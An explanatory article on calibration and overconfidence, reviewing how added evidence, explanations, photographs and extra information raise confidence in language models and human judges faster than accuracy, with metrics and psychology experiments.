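# Does More Supporting Evidence Make AI Systems and Their Human Overseers Overconfident?

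## How confidence can rise faster than accuracy

AI systems often explain their reasoning, quote web pages or list sources when they answer a question, and this usually makes readers more confident that the answer is right. Sometimes that added confidence is justified, because the extra material makes a mistake less likely. In other cases, the reader or the system itself becomes more confident even though the answer is no more accurate.

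Psychologists found overconfidence in human experts long before language models existed. *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 2002) lists physicians, lawyers, engineers and security analysts among the overconfident professionals, along with the clinical psychologists Oskamp tested in 1965. It also reports that weather forecasters, who quickly learn whether it rained, give realistic probabilities, and that people are often underconfident on very easy questions. Overconfidence therefore has to be measured case by case, and the result can depend on which measure is used.

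### Measuring confidence against accuracy

Confidence is the probability a person or model gives that an answer is correct. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Calibration is how closely the two match. Of the answers a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives at 80% confidence, 80% are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that calibration is a property of a set of answers and is separate from accuracy. A model that always gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

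The simplest measure is the overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) describes a quiz experiment in which paid students answered 47% of the questions correctly with an average confidence of 60%, a gap of 13 points. Language models can be much more overconfident. On the culturally specific questions in *MSQA* (2026), most of the models tested were right 20–50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence.

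An average can hide errors that cancel. Suppose half of a person's answers carry 90% confidence and half carry 50%, and 70% of each half are right. The gap is zero, yet every single confidence figure is off by 20 points. Expected calibration error (ECE) catches this. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, take the distance between confidence and accuracy within each bin, and average those distances, giving fuller bins more weight:

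$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *M* is the number of bins, and |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in bin *m*; acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence in that bin. In the example just given, ECE is 20 points. The absolute value removes the direction of the error, so a high ECE can reflect too much confidence or too little. *V-ECE* (2026) addresses this limit by splitting ECE into two parts. ECE also depends somewhat on how researchers divide the answers into bins.

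Discrimination is the ability of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUC, also written AUROC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{N_{\mathrm{right}}\,N_{\mathrm{wrong}}}\sum_{i=1}^{N_{\mathrm{right}}}\sum_{j=1}^{N_{\mathrm{wrong}}} I(C_i>C_j)$$

The sum runs over every pair of one right answer *i* and one wrong answer *j*. *C* is the confidence in an answer, and *I* equals 1 when the right answer has the higher confidence and 0 otherwise (many researchers count a tie as half). A score of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

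A confidence signal can score well on ECE and badly on AUC, or the reverse. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compares two confidence signals from one small model that was right on 99% of clean images. Both signals were nearly always high, so both looked well calibrated. But the model's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.49, no better than chance, while its internal signal had an AUC of 0.92. AUC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so material that raised them all without reordering them would leave AUC unchanged, even if it made ECE worse. *Beyond ECE* (2026) concludes that AUC carries no information about calibration. Some researchers add the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which worsens with either kind of failure.

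Developers seldom publish how well calibrated their models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of capability and safety scores but no calibration results.

### A worked example

Confidence on errors, the mean confidence in wrong answers, also matters for safety. Suppose someone answers 100 questions, then reads added evidence (a search result, an explanation, a list of citations) and answers the questions again.

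| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40 | 70 |
| Mean confidence | 60% | 85% |
| Overconfidence gap | 20 points | 15 points |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 30 |
| Confidence on errors | 55% | 80% |
| Confidence on correct answers | 67.5% | 87.1% |

The evidence narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but it also raised confidence in wrong answers. These results are consistent because the gap equals the share of wrong answers times the confidence in them, minus the share of right answers times the doubt about them. Before the evidence, the gap was 0.60 × 55 minus 0.40 × 32.5, or 33 − 13 = 20 points. Afterwards, it was 0.30 × 80 minus 0.70 × 12.9, or 24 − 9 = 15 points. Errors add less to the gap after the evidence because there are half as many, even though confidence in them is much higher.

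Which figure matters depends on how the answers are used. Suppose an overseer (a person or model that must judge whether an AI's output is acceptable) re-checks every answer below 70% confidence. If every error had the average confidence for errors, and every correct answer had the average for correct answers, the overseer would re-check all 100 answers before the evidence was added and none afterwards. There would be half as many errors with the evidence, but all of them would get through.

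Average confidence on errors can also mislead, because it changes when evidence corrects some errors and not others. The 60 original errors might have been 30 at 80% confidence and 30 at 30%, which also averages 55%. If the evidence corrected only the 30 doubtful ones, the average would jump to 80% even though confidence in each remaining wrong answer had stayed the same. To rule this out, researchers have to follow the same questions across conditions. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) did so by measuring only the questions that a model got wrong in all three test conditions, and still found that web search raised confidence on errors. This method leaves out every question that the evidence helped the model get right.

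### Trust, preference and reliance

All of these measures need confidence expressed as a probability, but many studies of AI users ask for something else. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

No point on a 7-point trust scale corresponds to 70% accuracy. If adding citations raises trust ratings without changing accuracy, readers are responding to something other than correctness. They still may not be overconfident, because they may have trusted the answers too little to begin with. Preference votes, in which people pick the better of two answers, are an even less direct measure of confidence, because a voter can prefer the clearer answer while believing that both are probably wrong.

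Reliance is whether a person goes along with the AI. Measuring over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, captures harm but not how sure the person was. In the multiple-choice experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, participants picked the model's answer 82% of the time. This need not mean they were credulous, because when they overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Someone who gives the AI's answer only a 40% chance of being right still does best to choose it if the other three options have a 20% chance each.

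People's choices also depend on more than the probabilities they state. In a quiz experiment that Tversky describes, students could bet either on their answer or on a lottery whose chance of winning equaled the confidence they had just stated. If only confidence mattered, they would have had no preference between the two. Paid students bet on their own answers 29% of the time when their confidence was 50% or below, and 55% of the time when it was 75% or above. Tversky attributes this to people liking to bet where they feel competent. An AI explanation that makes a user feel knowledgeable could therefore increase reliance without changing the probability the user would state.

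### When evidence should raise confidence

Growing surer after reading more is often correct. The test is whether the evidence was more likely to appear if the answer is true than if it is false, and Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{answer true})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{answer false})}$$

Confidence of 60% means odds of 3 to 2. Suppose a search would turn up a supporting passage 80% of the time if the answer were true and 40% of the time if it were false. The passage is twice as likely to turn up if the answer is true, so finding it doubles the odds to 3 to 1 and should raise confidence to 75%. If the passage would turn up 80% of the time either way, finding it should leave confidence at 60%, even if it is well written.

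Irrelevant material should not raise confidence, because accurate background on a topic is as easy to supply for a wrong answer as for a right one. The problem with redundant material is harder to notice. A second, independent passage with the same likelihood ratio of 2 would justify raising confidence from 75% to 86%. But a web page that copies the first passage would match it whether or not the answer was right, so confidence should stay at 75%. A reader who counts the copy as independent evidence will be overconfident by 11 percentage points.

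One-sided selection of evidence is harder to notice, because each item may be true and relevant. A system might argue for whatever answer it has given, and find three good supporting points 95% of the time when it is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. Such points are only about 1.06 times as likely to be found for a right answer as for a wrong one, so they should raise a reader's confidence from 60% to only about 61%. A one-sided case is stronger evidence than this only when wrong answers are much harder to defend than right ones, and how much harder they are has to be measured. A one-sided case can even count against its conclusion. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) gives the example of a job reference that praises only the candidate's taste in ties, which suggests that the referee had nothing better to report.

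People do not make this correction reliably. *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases*, a 2019 review by Benjamin, cites work in which people overlooked selection and treated the sample they saw as a fair one. People can also select the evidence themselves. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had participants choose an answer and then write a reason for it, a reason against it, or both. Only writing a reason against the answer improved their confidence judgments.

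### Strength and weight

People can also underreact to evidence. In many psychology experiments, participants know what each of two bags holds, see chips drawn at random from one of them, and estimate how likely it is that the chips came from each bag. Benjamin's review finds that participants generally change their estimates too little.

In 1992 the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed an explanation for both overreaction and underreaction to evidence. They distinguished the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme or striking it is, from its weight, meaning how much credence it deserves. In a letter of recommendation, the strength is the warmth of the praise and the weight is the writer's credibility. They claimed that people form an impression from strength and then adjust too little for weight, which makes them overconfident when evidence is striking but flimsy and underconfident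 when it is dull but solid.

If a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails, then three heads in three tosses make it 77% likely that the coin favours heads. Eighteen heads in 33 tosses give the same probability, because only the surplus of heads over tails matters, and it is three in both cases. The first sample looks far more impressive. Griffin and Tversky's participants were overconfident with samples of 3 and 5, and underconfident with samples of 9, 17 and 33.

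The evidence for this account is mixed. Benjamin reports that people in a 2015 replication were again more sensitive to proportions than to sample size, but after adjustment for their attitudes to risk, they inferred too little at every sample size. The evidence that people neglect weight therefore looks stronger than the evidence that they overreact. Griffin and Tversky also found that people attend to how well evidence fits the hypothesis they are considering and neglect how well it fits the alternative. When the two bags a sample might have come from were nearly alike (60% and 50% of one colour), participants drew conclusions that were too strong, but when the bags were very different (60% and 25%), their conclusions were much too weak. This applies directly to AI answers, because the supporting material nearly always fits the answer and people neglect how easily a wrong answer could have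 attracted the same support.

### Reading a language model's confidence

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. A search system can supply evidence by selecting passages that seem relevant to a question, which software then adds to the model's input along with the question. In *NOVA*, for example, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the top three passages from Wikipedia and shuffled their order. Added passages give the model more text to continue from without changing the model itself, and they may be wrong.

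One of the two main ways researchers measure a model's confidence is to use the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues took the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescaled them to add up to one. For short answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true". For longer answers, researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, because the product alone tends to shrink as answers get longer.

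The other way is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works on systems whose internal probabilities are hidden, and users can see the number too. But a stated "90%" is generated text, and it changes with the wording of the request. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), asking for a number can give better calibration than token probabilities in models trained on human feedback, though prompting alone does not consistently remove overconfidence.

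Token probability and stated confidence are not interchangeable, and token probability can change even when the answer does not. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, keeping every answer the same and changing only the text before it. Average token confidence was 15% after a bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed which of the two measures had the lower ECE. Inserting retrieved passages also changes the text before an answer, so a rise in token confidence after retrieval may partly reflect the new wording of the input. An experiment can separate this effect from that of the evidence by adding irrelevant passages of similar length and format.

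## Psychologists and forecasters given more information

Many experiments on added evidence are done in stages. Participants read part of a file, answer questions and say how confident they are in each answer, then read more and answer the same questions again. Repeating the questions lets researchers compare the rise in confidence directly with the rise in accuracy. Stuart Oskamp's 1965 experiment is the classic example, and psychologists were still adapting it in 2026.

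### Oskamp's case study

In *Overconfidence in case-study judgments* (1982, a reprint of the 1965 paper), Oskamp observes that psychologists usually become much more confident that they understand a client as they collect more material, and asks whether their accuracy rises too. There was already reason to doubt that it does, because experienced psychologists had turned out to be less confident in their diagnoses than inexperienced ones, and many studies had found professionals no better than untrained people at judging others.

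Thirty-two judges, eight of them clinical psychologists, read about the life of one fairly normal person in four sections, each covering a later period. After each section, they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the person, each with five options, and gave their confidence as a percentage.

| Stage | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 33.2% | 7.2 points |
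| 2 | 23.0% | 39.2% | 16.2 points |
| 3 | 28.4% | 46.0% | 17.6 points |
| 4 | 27.8% | 52.8% | 25.0 points |

By the end, the average judge expected about 13 of the 25 answers to be right, but about 7 were. Since the first stage, accuracy had risen by less than 2 percentage points and confidence by almost 20.

The judges also changed fewer of their answers at each new stage, even though they were not becoming much more accurate. Oskamp inferred that they had often formed an impression of the person from the first parts of the file and were then reluctant to revise it.

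### Objections to the experiment

Random guessing would get 20% of the answers right, or 5 out of 25. The judges did only slightly better after reading the whole file, so the file may have contained little that was relevant to the questions. They should still have noticed that it wasn't helping. But an experiment with unhelpful material cannot show how useful material affects confidence.

The low scores also leave more room for overconfidence than for underconfidence. A judge who is only guessing should report 20% and has no reason to report less, so most errors will be toward too much confidence. This could explain a gap between confidence and accuracy at any single stage, but not why the gap more than tripled, because the chance level was 20% at all four stages.

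Oskamp wrote the wrong options to be attractive, which may have lowered accuracy. A judge who reasoned sensibly from the file could have chosen one of them, and reading more might have made it seem even more plausible. Ordinary questions might have produced a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy.

The study also used only one case. If something about this person's life was misleading, it would have misled all 32 judges, and recruiting more judges would not have helped. Finally, at the fourth stage the judges were considering the same questions for the fourth time. People may become surer of an answer just by returning to it, and a staged design cannot separate this effect from that of the new facts.

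### Horse races and football games

Sports forecasts avoid several of these problems. The result of the game determines which answer is right, so nobody has to write tempting wrong options, and researchers can use dozens of games.

In a 1973 talk to investment researchers, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, Slovic described a study of eight expert horse-race handicappers, who predict races from the horses' past records. *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes the procedure. Each handicapper picked the 5, 10, 20 and 40 variables he would most want to have from a list of 88, which included the jockey's record and the weight the horse would carry. He then ranked the top five horses in 40 past races, with the names removed, at each of the four levels of information.

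The handicappers were well calibrated at first but became overconfident as they got more information. With five items, they picked the winner 17% of the time and expected to do so 19% of the time, according to the Jason Collins blog's *Additional information*. Each race had ten horses, so a random pick would have won 10% of the time. Their accuracy was still 17% with ten items and with 40, but their confidence rose to 24% and then to above 30%.

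Although average accuracy stayed flat, three of the handicappers became less accurate with more information, two became more accurate and three stayed about the same. All eight became more confident. Eight is a small sample, but if extra information were as likely to lower a person's confidence as to raise it, all eight would become more confident in only one of 256 such experiments, on average.

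Slovic also had the handicappers judge races a second time. In the passage of the talk that Big Al (2020) reproduces in *Study of Horse Handicappers*, Slovic reports that they often ranked the horses differently the second time, and that they did this more when they had more information. One possible explanation for the flat accuracy is that the extra items were useful, but the handicappers used them so inconsistently that the errors cancelled the benefit.

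Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, found in three studies that confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more information. The psychologist Art Markman describes one of the studies in The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011). People who knew college football well predicted the winner and points margin of games without knowing which schools were playing, using statistics such as the average yards each team had gained. They saw six measures per team, made their forecasts, then saw six more, and so on up to 30.

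The forecasters' accuracy rose from 63% to 67% and their confidence from 68% to 79%, so the overconfidence gap grew from 5 points to 12. A coin toss would pick the winner half the time, so these forecasters had real skill, while Oskamp's judges showed barely any. If the 4-point gain in accuracy is real, the forecasters were right to become somewhat more confident, although Markman treats their accuracy as unchanged. But their confidence should not have risen almost three times as much as their accuracy.

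### Knowledge that lowers accuracy

Extra information can also make forecasts worse. In *The illusion of knowledge*, Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007) ran four experiments in which people predicted professional basketball games. Everyone saw each team's win record and the half-time score, and half also learned the teams' names. Learning the names made participants less accurate, and it made the basketball fans among them more confident.

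Repetition cannot explain this result, because the study compared different people rather than earlier and later answers from the same people. The names could have helped fans recall the teams' players, injuries and recent form, and fans could always have ignored those memories and used the statistics alone. Participants who saw the names did worse because the names led them to give the statistics less weight. One reason was that they tended to bet on familiar teams against the odds. When Hall and colleagues had fans bet real money, those who knew the names earned less but still believed the names had helped them.

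*Effects of ignorance and information on judgments and decisions* (Ayton, Önkal and McReynolds, 2011) added the same kinds of information in the opposite order. Fifty Turkish students who knew little about English football predicted the winners of 32 cup matches from the team names. They got 62.5% right, the same share they had expected. They then predicted 19 of the matches again after seeing the half-time scores. Their accuracy was 60.0%, which was not a significant change, but the share they expected to get right rose to 68.8%.

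Surprisingly, knowing the half-time score did not help the students predict the winner, partly because many of the scores were weak evidence. Ayton and colleagues looked at 388 forecasts in which a student had recognised only one of the two teams. The score was level at half-time in 229 of them. In another 42, the unfamiliar team was ahead, but the students still chose the familiar team in 25 of these.

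This experiment also shows how much the result can depend on the way researchers ask about confidence. The students estimated their total and also rated their confidence in each prediction, and their average rating rose only from 67.2% to 69.5%. A comparison group of British football fans got 65.6% of the matches right. They were overconfident in their ratings for each match, which averaged 70.1%, but underconfident about their total, since they expected to get only 56.3% right.

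### Why confidence outruns accuracy

One explanation, proposed by Oskamp, is that people form an impression early and read later facts as confirming it. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2019) reports seven studies, with more than 2,000 participants, on how quickly people form such impressions. People expect that they and others will weigh a lot of evidence before reaching a conclusion, but they start to take a stance with the first piece. Markman suggests two ways further facts could then strengthen that stance. Football statistics rarely all support the same prediction, so a forecaster with 30 of them can more easily pick those that fit their stance than a forecaster with six. With more statistics, forecasters also begin to replace individual figures with general judgments, such as that a team has a strong passing attack, which can hide disagreement among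 the figures.

Another explanation is that confidence rises with the amount of information, while accuracy depends on a few good cues. The CIA chapter argues that extra detail about factors an analyst has already considered, or about factors that have no influence on the judgment, barely improves accuracy. The extra detail still raises confidence because the conclusion seems to rest on a lot of data.

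People may not notice this because they misjudge how much of the data they use. In one experiment the chapter describes, stock market analysts predicted the long-term growth of 50 securities from figures such as dividend yield, then explained how much weight they had given each figure. Researchers can check such explanations by fitting a statistical model to the predictions. In at least eight such studies, across a range of fields, the model described people's judgments better than their own accounts did. The experts thought they were combining many factors but mostly relied on a few. A handicapper with 40 items might therefore feel that all 40 support his choice when only a handful have affected it. Tsai and colleagues similarly conclude from their own results that people do not allow for the mental limits that stop them from using additional information well.

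Both explanations allow that information can be useful. The CIA chapter distinguishes questions that have an agreed method for turning facts into answers, such as whether a military division is ready for combat, from questions that have none, such as where a country's politics are heading. More complete data improves answers to the first kind, while accuracy on the second kind depends more on whether the analyst has the right idea of what matters.

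Evidence on people who choose how much information to gather is mixed. According to the chapter, medical students who said they relied on collecting information thoroughly made less accurate diagnoses than average. But in *The role of actively open minded thinking* (2013), people who collected more information before estimating uncertain quantities made better estimates. Both results are correlations, so they may partly reflect other differences between people who gather more information and people who gather less.

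The two explanations differ on how evidence against a person's answer would affect their confidence. If confidence depended only on the amount of information, opposing facts would raise it just as supporting facts do. If people fitted every new fact to their first impression, opposing facts would make little difference.

### When more information lowers confidence

Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, asked 1,261 American adults whether a school whose water supply was drying up should merge with another school or stay separate and hope for rain. A control group of 252 people read an article with three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and the three arguments for one side only.

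People who had read only one side were more confident that their recommendation was the best one. They averaged 71 on a scale from 0 to 100, against 65 for the control group, who had read both sides. They also rated the adequacy of their information as highly as the control group did, so they seem not to have noticed that half the arguments were missing. Their advice depended heavily on which arguments they read. In the control group, 55% recommended merging, compared with about 88% of those who read only the case for it and about 23% of those who read only the case against.

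Some participants then read a second article with the missing arguments. Their average confidence fell from 71 to 67, close to that of the control group, and about a third changed their recommendation. After reading both articles, they recommended merging about as often as the control group did. This did not support Gehlbach and colleagues' prediction that the first article would have a lasting effect on people's recommendations.

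The short articles were one-sided as well as shorter than the full one, and the one-sidedness is the likelier cause of the higher confidence, so the result does not show that having less information makes people more confident. A balanced article of half the length would have separated the two effects. The result does rule out the idea that more information always means more confidence. It fits a narrower rule, that information raises confidence when it supports the answer a person already favours, or is mixed enough for the person to read it that way, and can lower confidence when it makes a clear case for the other side. According to the CIA chapter, contradictory information can indeed make analysts less confident. The narrower rule also agrees with the finding of Koriat and colleagues that writing down a reason against one's answer improves confidence judgments.

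The experiment is a limited test of overconfidence. The school's dilemma had no right answer, so nobody can say whether 71 was too high or 65 too low. Confidence was also an exploratory measure, added to support the main results and based on a single question about one invented school. Still, the drop appeared in comparisons both between groups and within the same people.

### A brief look at a symptom sheet

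Opposing evidence can only correct people who read it. Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, adapted Oskamp's design to test whether overconfident people stop looking. Eighty-six undergraduates diagnosed invented patients, choosing from four illnesses each time. They saw the symptoms in three stages and gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating at each stage. Three physicians had checked the cases, and Hong and colleagues kept only those that people in a pilot study had diagnosed correctly 40–60% of the time. Pilot accuracy on these cases was well above the 25% expected from guessing, unlike accuracy in Oskamp's study.

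One group had no preparation. Another studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes and then gave it back, and a third kept the sheet throughout the task. The overconfidence gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Symptoms seen | No sheet | Sheet for five minutes | Sheet throughout | All participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 12 | 26 | 6 | 15 |
| Stage 2 | 14 | 36 | 8 | 19 |
| Stage 3 | 23 | 37 | 3 | 21 |

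The average gap grew from stage to stage, as it had for Oskamp's judges, but the increase was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues think this was because the results varied so much. This part of the study neither confirms Oskamp's result nor counts strongly against it, because each participant diagnosed only six patients.

The differences between the groups were clearer. The students who saw the sheet for five minutes were 16 points more overconfident than those with no sheet and 27 points more than those who kept it. Some of this was due to worse diagnoses, since they were 9 points less accurate than either other group. In a second experiment with the same students and new patients, accuracy was about equal across the groups, but the five-minute group was still more overconfident than the other two, by 12 and 19 points respectively. The students who kept the sheet didn't just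 have it for longer, since they could also look up a symptom while the five-minute group had to rely on memory.

In the second experiment, the students could also decide whether to see more symptoms. After the first diagnosis, the five-minute group, which was the most overconfident, asked for more 42% of the time, compared with 60% for each of the other groups. Stopping early probably did little harm in this task, because seeing more symptoms did not significantly improve accuracy in either experiment. It could do much more harm where later evidence would have changed the answer.

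## Photographs, easy reading and irrelevant scientific detail

The handicappers and football forecasters received facts that might have helped them, so some rise in confidence could have been reasonable. Other experiments add material that cannot help, such as a photograph of macadamia nuts beside the claim that macadamias belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches. If the photograph makes the claim more believable, the whole increase is an error, so researchers don't have to work out how much of it was justified.

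### How ease comes to feel like truth

The usual explanation for such errors is fluency, the ease with which a person takes something in. Sentences are more fluent when they are clearly printed, when the reader has seen them before, or when they quickly bring related images to mind. Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, describe how people judge things by this feeling of ease as well as by their content. People like objects more when they are easy to perceive, and are more inclined to believe statements that are easy to read. Someone who doesn't know whether Osorno is in Chile has little else to go on, so when the sentence is easy to read, it feels familiar and they answer "true".

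Ease of processing can be a sensible guide to whether a statement is true. A reviewer in the *Peer Review File* (2026) of a large meta-analysis points out that statements are also easier to process when they are coherent, fit what the reader knows or have wide support, all reasonable grounds for belief. But people are insensitive to where the ease comes from, so they can mistake the ease of reading a clear font for a sign of coherence or agreement.

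Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, varied only the colour of the text. They asked 229 students to judge the truth of 32 statements that each placed a city in a country, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which were easy to read on the white background, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. Students called the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier-to-read ones significantly more often. The effect was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation.

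The effect of colour contrast on truth judgments may not be reliable. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, found no such effect in two online experiments, even though participants read the high-contrast statements faster, which showed that the contrast had made reading easier. A sudden switch from hard to easy text, which an earlier study had found to be especially persuasive, also made no difference. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published ones, the effect of contrast looked less robust than researchers had thought.

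The evidence for repetition is much stronger. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. People rated statements as truer when they had encountered them before, by 0.37 standard deviations after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Results varied considerably between studies. Repetition can make a statement easier to read, but the reader may also remember its content, so the contrast with coloured text doesn't show that one kind of fluency matters more than another. The repetition effect does mean that an explanation could make an answer more believable simply by restating it.

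### Photographs that prove nothing

Photographs are a more realistic test, because websites and AI systems often put them next to claims. *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2012) takes the word "truthiness" from the comedian Stephen Colbert, who used it for truth that comes from the gut. A nonprobative photograph gives no evidence about whether the claim is true.

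In the first two experiments, 92 students in New Zealand and 48 in Canada saw the names of famous people, half with a photograph of the person at work. For each name, half the students judged the claim "This famous person is alive", and the other half judged "This famous person is dead". They had to answer quickly (within about three seconds in the first experiment). Photographs made students more likely to answer "true", mainly when they didn't know the person well.

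Seeing a photograph of a person, for example standing at a podium, made students more willing to believe the claim it accompanied, whether the claim was that the person was alive or that the person was dead. Even if such a photograph is weak evidence that someone is alive, that would not explain its effect on the claim that they were dead.

A third experiment replaced some of the photographs with short descriptions that mentioned details such as the person's hair, occupation and a podium. The descriptions had a similar effect, so people were not simply treating photographs as trustworthy records. In the fourth, 70 students judged trivia, including the claim about macadamia nuts, and photographs again raised belief, mostly for difficult claims. Students' tendency to answer "true" varied, and across the four experiments the additions explained between 5% and 19% of the variation left unexplained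 by other factors in the design.

One explanation for these results is that the photograph makes the claim easier to think about, and people mistake this ease for truth. Another is that people search the photograph for support. In a later pilot test, one participant gave a very bad reason of this kind, accepting the macadamia claim because the nuts "kind of look like peaches".

Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021) tested whether pictures make people more likely to accept a claim by making it easier to process or by seeming to provide evidence. They used comparisons such as "lemons contain more sugar than strawberries". People first think about lemons and then compare them with strawberries, so a picture of lemons should make the claim easier to process and a picture of strawberries should make it harder. Either picture could be used as evidence. In two experiments with 1,200 participants, pictures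 of the first item increased acceptance under some conditions, and the overall pattern followed ease of processing. They found no support for the idea that people treat the picture as evidence. Ease of processing is therefore the better explanation for these claims, though this doesn't rule out that some people study a picture for clues when they have more time.

### When everyone sees a photograph

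In all the 2012 experiments, each person saw some claims with an addition and some without. *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the effect depends on this contrast. Its eight experiments used claims with a related photograph, an unrelated photograph (a lizard beside a claim about thermometers) or no photograph.

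| What each person saw | Effect of related photographs | Effect of unrelated photographs |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds of claim | More belief | None |
| One kind of photograph, and claims without any | More belief | Less belief |
| Only one of the three kinds | None | None |

The first row covers four experiments, and the other two rows cover two each. In the first three experiments, with 628 participants in total, related photographs led people to answer "true" roughly 5 more times per 100 answers. The photographs had no consistent effect on how well people told true claims from false ones. Because half the claims were true, a general shift towards answering "true" would gain about as many correct answers as it lost.

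The last row comes from two experiments with 301 people each. The estimated effect of related photographs was almost exactly zero, and the margin of error excluded an effect as large as the one in the other experiments. Newman and colleagues conclude that people respond to how much easier or harder a claim is to process than they expected. If every claim has a picture, none feels unusually easy. Similarly, repetition has a larger effect when people judge a mix of old and new claims than when every claim is old.

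This affects how far the result applies to AI answers. If a chatbot illustrated only some of its answers, users might find those more believable than the rest. If it illustrated all of them, the pictures might have no effect, although users could still compare its answers with those from a source that uses fewer pictures.

Only one of the eight experiments had participants rate claims on a scale instead of answering "true" or "false". Sixty-five British students rated 87 false claims from 1 (definitely false) to 9 (definitely true). The average rating was 5.06 without a photograph and 5.25 with a related one. The ratings were therefore less accurate with related photographs, but only by 0.19 points.

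The basic effect has held up well when people see a mixture of claims with and without photographs. *The photo-truthiness effect* (King-Nyberg, 2025) found it again in six preregistered experiments, but it varied from claim to claim, and for some claims the photograph lowered belief. There was also some evidence that photographs influenced quick answers more than slow ones, so the result may not apply to someone who takes ten minutes to check an AI's report. However, *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) found that the influence can outlast the first impression.

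The effect has limits in other experiments. In *Photographs and the Misinformation Effect*, Bogart, Loftus and colleagues gave people misleading information about something they had seen earlier. The information distorted their answers as expected, but adding photographs did not make them answer "true" more often. In experiments on the future prices of commodities such as manganese, photographs made people more willing to believe that a price would rise but not that it would fall.

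Photographs can also affect memory. Strange, Garry and colleagues showed people news headlines, some about events that never happened, and asked whether they remembered each event. Those who saw a photograph with a false headline sometimes immediately and confidently said they remembered the event. The photograph led them to mistake a feeling of familiarity for a memory.

### Feeling able to land a plane

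Irrelevant material can also make people more confident in their knowledge. In *Uninformative Photos Can Increase People's Perceived Knowledge of Complicated Processes*, Cardwell, Lindsay and colleagues (2017) asked people in six experiments how well they understood processes such as the formation of rainbows. People tended to report better understanding of a process when they had just seen a related picture, such as a photograph of a rainbow, which shows very little about how rainbows form.

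In *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence*, Jordan, Zajac and colleagues (2022) looked for a limit to this kind of error. They asked people without flying experience to imagine that the pilot of a small plane was incapacitated and that they alone could land it. Some first watched a silent, almost four-minute video of pilots landing a plane. The camera was at the back of the flight deck, so viewers couldn't see what the pilots were doing with their hands. A retired airline pilot who had trained others called the video "100% useless".

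Everyone then rated how confident they were that they could land "without dying" and that they could land as well as a pilot, each from 0 (not at all confident) to 100 (very confident). Jordan and colleagues told them to go with their gut feeling and answer within a couple of seconds. All 198 participants in the first experiment answered the survival question first. The second experiment had 582 participants, and the order of the questions varied.

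| Confidence of landing without dying | No video | Video |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 29 | 38 |
| Second experiment, survival question first | 29 | 39 |
| Second experiment, pilot question first | 29 | 30 |

The video raised confidence by about 9 points when the survival question came first and by less than 1 point when people had just compared themselves with a pilot. Jordan and colleagues combined the two groups that answered the survival question first and estimated the effect at 9.3 points. But they had not expected the order to matter and chose which groups to combine after seeing the results. Their planned test for the second experiment included all participants and found a rise of 5.4 points, with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 10 points. In the same test, people's confidence that they could land as well as a pilot did not rise significantly.

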